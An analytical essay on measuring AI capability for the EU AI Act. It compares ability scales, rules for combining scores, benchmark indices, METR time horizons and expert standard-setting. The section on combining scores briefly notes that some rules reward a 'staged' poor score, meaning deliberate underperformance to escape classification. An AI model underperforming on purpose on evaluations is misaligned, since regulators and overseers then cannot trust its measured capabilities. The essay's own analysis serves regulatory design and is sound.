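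The top of the scale is hard to calibrate on either rule. If one person in 100,000 can solve a question, a tester who recruits 100,000 random people still has a 37% chance of finding nobody who can. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the tester needs about 300,000 people. Burden and colleagues call this clearly infeasible. They suggest measuring the middle levels, where a few dozen answers per question are enough, and extending the curve upwards, or giving the hardest questions to experts. But extending the curve assumes that it keeps its shape where nobody has data, and an expert's success shows that a question is solvable but not how rare the skill is. The figures also depend on whether the comparison group is the general public, graduates or specialists.

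Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, attempted the calibration without recruiting participants. They collected existing human results, including those from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and asked language models to estimate how the world's population would do on the same questions. They then calculated how much rarer success becomes with each step up the ADeLe scale. The scale's designers had assumed a factor of ten throughout. Romero and colleagues found about 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension, so questions with higher comprehension ratings were barely harder for people.

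The four abilities in the EU framework include attention and comprehension. If these estimates are right, a one-level gain in attention is a far greater achievement, in human terms, than a one-level gain in comprehension. An average of the four scores still counts the two gains equally.

The estimates are unreliable. Romero and colleagues tested their approach by asking language models to estimate a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as younger participants. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so on that test the language models made the estimates worse. The Policy Lab, which worked with the same data, decided that extrapolating to all of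 humanity was "too fragile for now". It would not be safe to put a factor of 17 into a regulation, but nobody has shown that the steps are equal either.

### Combining the scores

Whatever the scale, a regulator needs one decision from four scores. Burden and colleagues discuss two kinds of rule. One is to average the scores and compare the average with a threshold. For four scores a, b, c and d, the averages they consider are:

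Arithmetic mean = (a + b + c + d) / 4

Geometric mean = (a × b × c × d)^(1/4)

Harmonic mean = 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

The other kind of rule sets a pass mark for each ability and counts the passes. The choice of rule matters most for models whose abilities are uneven. In the example below, one hypothetical model is strong in three abilities and very weak in the fourth, while the other scores slightly below 4.0 in all four.

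| | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 6, 5, 5, 1 | 3.9, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.25 | 3.90 |
| Geometric mean | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Harmonic mean | 2.55 | 3.90 |
| Abilities at 4.0 or above | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

With a threshold of 4.0, the uneven model counts as general-purpose under the arithmetic mean and under a rule that requires three passes, but not under the other two means or a rule that requires four. The even model fails every rule, although many people would call it the more general of the two.

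Real models are uneven too, with the most advanced reaching expert level on many hard tasks but failing at others that most people find simple (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*). Because even the best models have blind spots, Burden and colleagues lean towards leniency and suggest requiring about three passes out of four. They regard the arithmetic mean as a reasonable choice because it is simple and the alternatives gave nearly the same results.

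The lenient rules are also preferable because they are harder to escape with a single bad result. Suppose a model scores 5 on all four abilities and the threshold is again 4.0. Under the arithmetic mean, its score in one ability would have to fall below 1 for the model to escape classification. A fall to just over 2 is enough under the geometric mean, and a fall to just under 2.5 is enough under the harmonic mean. If the model must pass in all four abilities, any score below 4 is enough. Under the three-out-of-four rule, no single result can change the outcome. Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric and harmonic means to regulators who want to be cautious about applying the label, but these rules also give developers more to gain from one poor score, whether genuine or staged.

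The problem of what counts as one task arises again here, though with much less room for disagreement than with O*NET. ADeLe measures comprehension separately from expression, and logical reasoning separately from quantitative reasoning, so the four abilities can be counted as six. Burden and colleagues count all six in their analysis of pass marks. A model that is good at logic and arithmetic then gets two passes instead of one, so the law would still have to specify how many abilities to count.

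### Which models pass

Burden and colleagues applied the three means to the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The last column below gives the highest of four thresholds (3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5) that each model reaches. This threshold is the same under all three means.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Highest threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 4.5 |
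| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 | none |
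| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 | none |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 | none |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | none |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 | none |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 | none |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | none |

The choice of threshold affects the results far more than the type of mean. The same eight models pass at 3.0 and 3.5, four pass at 4.0, and only o1 passes at 4.5. Burden and colleagues do not prescribe a threshold, but they write favourably about 4.0. They worry that a lower threshold would include models that few people consider general-purpose, and that 4.5 could exclude highly capable models because of a slight weakness.

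Their case for 4.0 appears to contain a mistake. They say this threshold includes the models that users and experts intuitively regard as general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their table and falls below 4.0 under all three means. They tested thresholds in steps of 0.25, and the highest GPT-4o reaches is 3.75. A regulator who wants to include GPT-4o would need a threshold below 4.0.

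A threshold of 3.75 would still exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 2.30 here, well below even the most generous threshold. In June 2023, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, Uuk and colleagues named ChatGPT as an example of the general-purpose systems they had in mind. Either ChatGPT, the lawmakers' best-known example, was never competent in the sense of the Act, or a threshold between 3 and 4 is higher than lawmakers intended "competently" to require.

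DeepSeek's 14B model passes a threshold of 4.0, while Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 29 times as many parameters, fails. DeepSeek made the 14B model by distillation, which means training a small model (here Alibaba's Qwen, with 14 billion parameters) to imitate a much stronger one. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a model of Llama's size exceeds 10^25 FLOP after about 4 trillion tokens. So unless Meta trained it on unusually little text, the EU AI Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Under a 4.0 threshold, Llama would then not count as general enough for the basic duties, even though the compute rule would place it among the most capable models.

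The choice of abilities partly explains this. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while training it to reason step by step improves its logic and mathematics. All four models that pass at 4.0 are reasoning models. The framework counts reasoning and leaves out knowledge, which favours a small model that reasons well over a larger one that knows more. The table ranks the 14B model above GPT-4o, but on the full set of questions, including those that test knowledge, GPT-4o answered 71.3% correctly, compared with 69.8% for the 14B model and 68.3% for Llama.

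The test conditions may also have affected the results. Zhou and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and gave the others 2,000. The higher limit is sensible for reasoning models, which need room to work, but the framework calls for fixed, standardised conditions, and nobody knows how much Llama or GPT-4o would have gained from the same limit. When a few tenths of a level separate passing from failing, the difference in limits could decide the outcome.

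### Newer models

The newest of these models date from around the turn of 2025, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that developers have since released much more powerful ones. The Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* has results for 21 models, including the original 15. On every dimension, at least one model now scores above 5, and the trend line through the best models is also above 5. The results don't include Claude models, and the tests allowed no tools, so the real frontier is probably higher.

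The post also compares language models with pupils aged 13 and 14, a narrower group than the world's population. It uses the pupils' actual success rates on 183 TIMSS questions to work out what a pupil in roughly the top fifth would score on the ADeLe scales. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, the best models exceeded that pupil's scores on every group of dimensions where the data allowed a comparison.

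Scores above 5 are less reliable than they appear because the set contains no questions rated above 5. A score of 6 is extrapolated from how rarely a model fails questions that are well within its ability. It also depends on an artificial point that Zhou and colleagues add to each curve, with zero success at level 20 and half of the total weight. This point hardly affects a weak model's score, since the real results already show where success drops to 50%, but it strongly affects the score of a model that still succeeds most of the time at level 5.

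This is acceptable for a regulator who only wants to know whether a model clears 4.0, because a model that handles most level-5 questions clears it easily. The set is much less useful for identifying models with high-impact capabilities, which requires telling the strongest models apart. Zhou and colleagues propose a second scoring guide for levels 5 to 10, which would need questions harder than almost all those in the present set.

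## Scoring a model against a reference model on a set of benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, deals with the strongest models. It proposes combining a model's results on several published benchmarks into one score and comparing that score with the score of a reference model, a known model that the regulator considers borderline. A model that scores at least as high as the reference model counts as having high-impact capabilities.

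Burden and colleagues objected to average scores because these depend on how hard the questions are. Comparing a model with a reference model largely removes this problem, since easy questions raise the reference model's score too. The comparison also suits the EU AI Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities, because the regulator can switch to a stronger reference model as the field advances. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example from February 2025, and acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary. By July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic.

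### Choosing and retiring benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that the field already accepts. Signs of this include more than 100 citations or regular use in developers' own comparisons. Each benchmark should measure general capabilities or add a skill that the others miss. If developers are to test their own models, the questions must be public. A run should cost no more than about $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. An expert group could oversee the selection, and the regulator would review it every six months. They suggest six benchmarks:

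- MMLU-Pro: questions on many academic subjects, with ten answer options each
- GPQA-diamond: science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5: the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems
- HumanEval: short programming exercises
- SWE-Bench-verified: repairs to real software, done by the model as an agent
- MLE-Bench: machine-learning engineering, also done as an agent

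Limiting the cost makes the results less precise. Running all 500 SWE-Bench-verified tasks may be too expensive, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a subset of 50. For a model that solves half the tasks, the smaller subset raises the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) from about 2 percentage points to about 7.

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. This rule is strict. On HumanEval, which has 164 exercises, the three models could each make at most one mistake.

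Faulty questions can also keep a useless benchmark in the set. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. If the regulator assumes a maximum of 100%, MMLU will never meet the retirement rule, however many models score 93%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore let the regulator assume a lower maximum.

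### Turning four scores into one

The worked example uses only the first four benchmarks and 33 models. Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the results using principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many related measurements with a few numbers. They took the idea from a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, including Hobbhahn, had already tried the same measure in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) as a step towards predicting how well AI agents would perform.

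Each model can be plotted as a dot, with its MMLU-Pro score on the horizontal axis and its GPQA-diamond score on the vertical axis. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, so the dots form a long, thin cloud that rises to the right. Principal component analysis finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud. A model's position along that line, called the first principal component, summarises both scores in one number. The same calculation works with four benchmarks.

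Before fitting the line, Hobbhahn and colleagues put the benchmarks on a common scale. They subtract each benchmark's average and divide by its spread, so that a benchmark doesn't dominate merely because its scores vary more. The result is a formula:

Score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here P is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. The constant at the end sets the average of the 33 models to zero, and a model with full marks on all four benchmarks would score 4.90. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because the models differ least on it, so a gain of one percentage point is more unusual there. After adjusting for spread, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, between 23% and 26% each.

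The first principal component accounts for 69% of the variance in the standardised scores. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, it would account for about 25%, so the models differ mostly in general strength. Still, the score leaves out almost a third of the variation, such as differences between models that are much better at programming than at science and those that are not. The next two components account for 18% and 6%, bringing the total for the first three to 93%, compared with 97% in the paper by Ruan and colleagues.

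### GPT-4o and Mistral Large

The table applies the formula to GPT-4o and to Mistral Large, the model that comes closest to GPT-4o without reaching it.

| | GPT-4o: result | GPT-4o: result × weight | Mistral Large: result | Mistral Large: result × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.697 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.419 | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.556 | 1.279 |
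| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.866 | 1.715 |
| Constant | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Score | | 0.98 | | 0.93 |

Mistral Large is clearly better at mathematics but slightly worse at everything else, and the small deficits add up to more than its one advantage.

The published scores are 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Mistral Large. The printed formula gives scores about 0.016 lower because Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated the published scores with exact weights but printed the weights to two decimal places. For GPT-4o, this rounding could shift the result by up to 0.018. The error is nearly the same for both models, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. But a company that put GPT-4o's results into the printed formula would get 0.98 and conclude that the reference model falls below its own threshold of 0.99. A regulator would need to publish the weights to more decimal places or calculate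 the threshold with the same rounded formula.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, an average of the four results, which they think loses very little. GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%, the same order as under the original method. A legislator could explain the calculation in one sentence.

### How much of the gap is chance

Hobbhahn and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores. The estimate below is an original calculation from their published results. It treats each benchmark as a sample of the questions that someone could have asked about the same subject. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error is:

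SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, MATH-level-5 has 1,324, GPQA-diamond has 198 and HumanEval has 164. GPT-4o's published scores fit the two smallest counts, since 0.439 on GPQA-diamond is 87 out of 198 and 0.902 on HumanEval is 148 out of 164. Multiplying each benchmark's standard error by the benchmark's weight gives that error's effect on the final score.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of GPT-4o's result | Effect on the final score |
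|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 0.035 | 0.12 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| All four | | | 0.13 |

The total is the square root of the sum of the squared effects, because a lucky choice of questions on one benchmark doesn't make luck on another more likely. Nearly all of it comes from GPQA-diamond, which has few questions and the largest weight.

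The standard error of 0.13 is more than twice the gap of 0.05 between the two models. Each correct answer on GPQA-diamond adds about 0.017 to the score, so four more would have put Mistral Large over the threshold. If chance affected the two models independently, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.18. The true figure is probably lower, since both models answered the same questions and presumably found many of the same ones hard, but it would fall to 0.05 only if their results matched on almost every question.

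A regulator could reply that the legal test consists of only these questions, in which case only the variation between repeated runs would matter. Averaging three runs, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend for every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, reduces that variation. But it would be odd to decide that a model has "high-impact capabilities" because of four particular science questions.

### Stopping early

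Running every benchmark on an obviously weak model wastes money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three steps. The percentages are illustrative.

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. The developer runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the overall score.

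In the example data, 19 of the 33 models stop at the first step. None of the nine models that match or exceed GPT-4o's overall score stops early, so the shortcut would have saved work without changing any classification.

Hobbhahn and colleagues don't specify whether a model stops at the second step if it misses one minimum or only if it misses both. This ambiguity affects Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, which each miss one. GPQA-diamond is also an imprecise cut-off. Mistral Large passes with 41.9%, but the standard error at that score is 3.5 points.

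MMLU-Pro has enough questions to avoid this problem, with a standard error of about 0.4 points near the 65% line. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, a saturated benchmark can still work as a coarse filter. MMLU-Pro could therefore still screen out weak models when it no longer distinguishes between strong ones.

But the first step gives one result far more influence than it has in the formula. OpenAI's o3-mini has the highest overall score in the data, 3.11, and got 79.2% on MMLU-Pro. If it had got 64.9% instead, its overall score would have fallen only to about 2.74, still the second highest. Under the three-step procedure, however, testing would have stopped at the first step, and good results elsewhere could not have made up for the bad one. This would happen whatever the reason for the bad result. DeepSeek-R1, whose test run failed, got 49.9% and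 would also have stopped there.

A regulator could keep most of the savings by requiring low scores on two cheap benchmarks before testing stops. Hobbhahn and colleagues say GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 are cheap to run.

### The quality of the data

Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their example as a proof of concept with "many known failures". In one entry that is hard to believe, Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, has a score of 73.3% on MATH-level-5, which would make it the third-best model in mathematics, just ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview. Llama 2 7B got 8.3% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would give 10%.

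Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing entries by statistical estimation and don't mark which ones. Two Llama 2 models both have 0.393 on GPQA-diamond, which is the average of that column and not a possible result on 198 questions (77 correct answers give 0.389 and 78 give 0.394). These two entries are therefore probably estimates, and the 73.3% may be another. An error in one entry also affects other models' scores, because the averages, spreads and weights in the formula all come from the same data.

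Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on particular data by changing the data and ranking the models again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. There are 528 pairs among 33 models.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points in every result | 0.97 |
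| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 random models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 random models removed | 0.81 |

A tau of 0.91 means about 23 pairs switched order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough "for all practical intents and purposes", but they call this analysis preliminary.

The tests support the idea that the benchmarks share a common factor, but they give weaker support for a legal threshold. The models range from Llama 2 to o3-mini, so most pairs are far apart and would keep their order under almost any scoring method, while a regulator cares mostly about the few models near the threshold. Removing MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond or HumanEval from the formula, with the other weights unchanged, moves Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues also describe the noise they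 added as large, but the smallest amount, 2.5 points, is less than the 3.5-point standard error on GPQA-diamond.

### Which benchmarks still work

HumanEval is the clearest case of saturation among the four. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a benchmark that saturated quickly, and Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in May 2025 that it was saturated. MATH-level-5 probably is too, since o3-mini had already reached 95.2% in Hobbhahn and colleagues' data. They thought MMLU-Pro was close to saturation in 2025, and models have improved a lot since. GPQA-diamond has stayed unsaturated the longest.

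Current results on the older tests are hard to find because developers have stopped publishing them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the same collection as MATH-level-5. Developers now prefer harder tests, including GPQA-diamond. A missing score doesn't prove that a test is saturated, because a developer may also omit it to save money or to make the model look better.

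The formula loses much of its value as models approach full marks on these benchmarks. Even o3-mini, in early 2025, could have gained only about 1.8 points with full marks on every benchmark. GPQA-diamond accounted for about 60% of that possible gain and MMLU-Pro for another 30%. A regulator who used the formula on today's leading models would probably rank them largely on the 198 science questions in GPQA-diamond.

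Saturation is common elsewhere as well. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks and measured whether the gap between the best and fifth-best model was large compared with its standard error:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the five models are practically tied. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, it was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation. This count depends on their debatable choice to replace the number of questions with its square root, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. A test with 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. When they used the actual number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little.

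Larger benchmarks were less saturated, which supports using more questions than GPQA-diamond has. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those under two), but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, but this finding is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

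Regulators could also reduce a benchmark's influence gradually instead of retiring it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scheme that weights each benchmark by how well it currently separates the top models, so a saturated benchmark loses its weight automatically. In a legal test, the changing weights would be a drawback because a company couldn't be sure in advance how its results would count.

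### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score mentioned earlier, is the closest current equivalent to Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and also reduces each model to one number. It has the advantage that models don't all need to have taken the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected result of a model on a benchmark as:

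Expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply results rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the available results, so a model that has taken only hard tests can still be compared with one that has taken only easier tests, as long as other models link them.

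The curve also gives more weight to gains near the maximum, whereas in Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula a ten-point gain on a given benchmark always counts the same. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with an α of 0.21, going from 50% to 60% adds about 2 index points, and going from 89% to 99% adds about 12. Epoch AI also requires at least four results between 10% and 90% before it scores a model. On the four benchmarks in the formula, o3-mini would not have qualified, because two of its results were above 90%.

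The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The leaders were almost twice as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, estimates that GPT-4o is slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so GPT-4o would make a very undemanding reference model today.

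Unlike Hobbhahn and colleagues, Epoch AI publishes a margin of error. It gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, for example, with an interval from about 152 to 158. With intervals that wide, a regulator could tell GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5 but could not reliably rank the four leading models of October 2026.

Reasonable evidence supports using one number. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests how well models forecast events in simulated worlds, found a correlation of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.93) between its combined score and the index across 24 models.

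Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a similar unevenness, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

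A regulator would also have to consider other features of the index. For each benchmark, it uses a model's best result across different settings, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), so one bad run has little effect on the model's score if somebody has published a better one. Some results come from developers, who may choose flattering ones, but Epoch AI also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper by Ho and colleagues and contributed two of its five authors, though Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

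A law could not simply set a fixed score on the index as its threshold, because scores change when Epoch AI adds data. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, and Mantell and Stewart later gave them 169 and 166. A threshold of 165 would have excluded Fable 5.1 on Lee's figures but included it on Mantell and Stewart's.

Other indices change much more. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, has recalculated its composite index at least five times without changing the name, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). After a recalculation, the same models typically scored 56% to 88% of what they had before. Naming a reference model in the law avoids this problem if the regulator scores the reference model and the new model with the same version of the index.

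## Deciding how good is good enough

A reference model gives a regulator a way to compare two scores, but somebody still has to choose the model. None of the scales has a natural break where competence begins. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares benchmark scores with temperature. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, whereas one more point on a benchmark may mean a large or a trivial improvement.

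A regulator needs to justify a performance threshold with something other than the test itself. It could base the threshold on how well people do the task, what experts would accept, how much harm a model could cause, or how far a model is behind the best one.

### Comparison with people

If "competently" means "as well as a person", which is an intuitive standard, the result depends on which person is used for comparison. Most adults can't translate English into Finnish at all, so a program that produces garbled Finnish still beats the median adult. ADeLe's planned comparison with the general population has this weakness for any specialised work. A fairer comparison is with people who do the task for a living. A typical worker seems the right standard for "competently", and a leading expert is closer to what lawmakers meant by "high-impact".

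OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, makes this kind of comparison for 44 occupations. Professionals supply tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compare a model's work with a human's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 48% of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

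A model can reach a pass mark of 50% while performing worse than professionals, because ties count in its favour. A model that wins 40% of the comparisons, loses 40% and ties 20% is as good as the professionals, and it scores 60%. A model that ties half the comparisons and loses the other half scores 50% without doing better than a professional in any of them.

The choice of occupations also matters. GDPval concentrates on the industries that contribute most to the American economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose own benchmark, GDPx, covers fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. When Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced the benchmark in *GDPx*, the best model scored only 12%. GDPx's selection suits investors who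 want to track the strongest models, but GDPval's is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a model is competent at ordinary work.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses time to compare models with people. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the 50% time horizon. The hours measure how difficult the task is for a person, and the model itself usually finishes much faster. METR also calculates an 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals:

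| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |

If the law required a 50% horizon of eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would pass and Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail. Requiring an 80% horizon of 80 minutes instead would reverse the results. The intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is certain.

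Requiring higher reliability makes the horizons much shorter. If METR's fitted curves held up to 99% success, the horizon would be about three minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is also an average across tasks, so a model may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it had estimated at about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

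Comparing an AI system to a human is vague unless the comparison includes a success rate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They failed 75% of the complex coding tasks related to running finished models. These accounts can both be true, because "can carry out" doesn't specify how often the system succeeds.

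### Weak human baselines

A comparison between AI and people depends on the quality of the data on people. METR's current suite has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and these long tasks matter most for the strongest models. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that only five of the 31 have measured human times, and the rest are estimates.

METR also averages only successful attempts, so a task most people failed can look as easy as one nobody failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5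 to 28 hours. The growth rate barely changed in any version of the analysis, so the data are much better for tracking progress than for deciding whether a model's horizon has passed eight hours.

The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A legislator who raised the threshold from 5 minutes to 25 would therefore exclude few additional models, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours would exclude many more.

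METR's testers, like new employees, are skilled but don't know the project. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes models look far more capable than they are at work. Naam used scores on the Epoch index to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company implies only about 12 minutes, a 133-fold gap. The gap was 33-fold when Naam compared the same models. Some of the gap may come from converting index scores into hours, and some from real tasks that nobody could have completed.

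Despite these problems, a human comparison is easy to explain to the public. It would have to specify which workers, what kind of task and what success rate, for example "succeeds on 80% of software tasks that take a newly hired professional one hour".

### Expert judgement

Examination boards for doctors and other professionals face a similar problem, since there is no natural cutoff for how many questions a safe doctor must answer correctly. Many use the Angoff method, which the American psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. Experts imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate, for each question, the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The average of these chances is the pass mark.

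Suppose a test has four questions, and an expert estimates the chances at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4:

Pass mark = (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.65, or 65%

Experts on a panel make the estimates independently, often discuss them, and average the results. If a test-maker replaces an easy question with a hard one, the experts' estimates fall, and so does the pass mark. This adjustment solves the problem that Burden and colleagues found with simple percentages.

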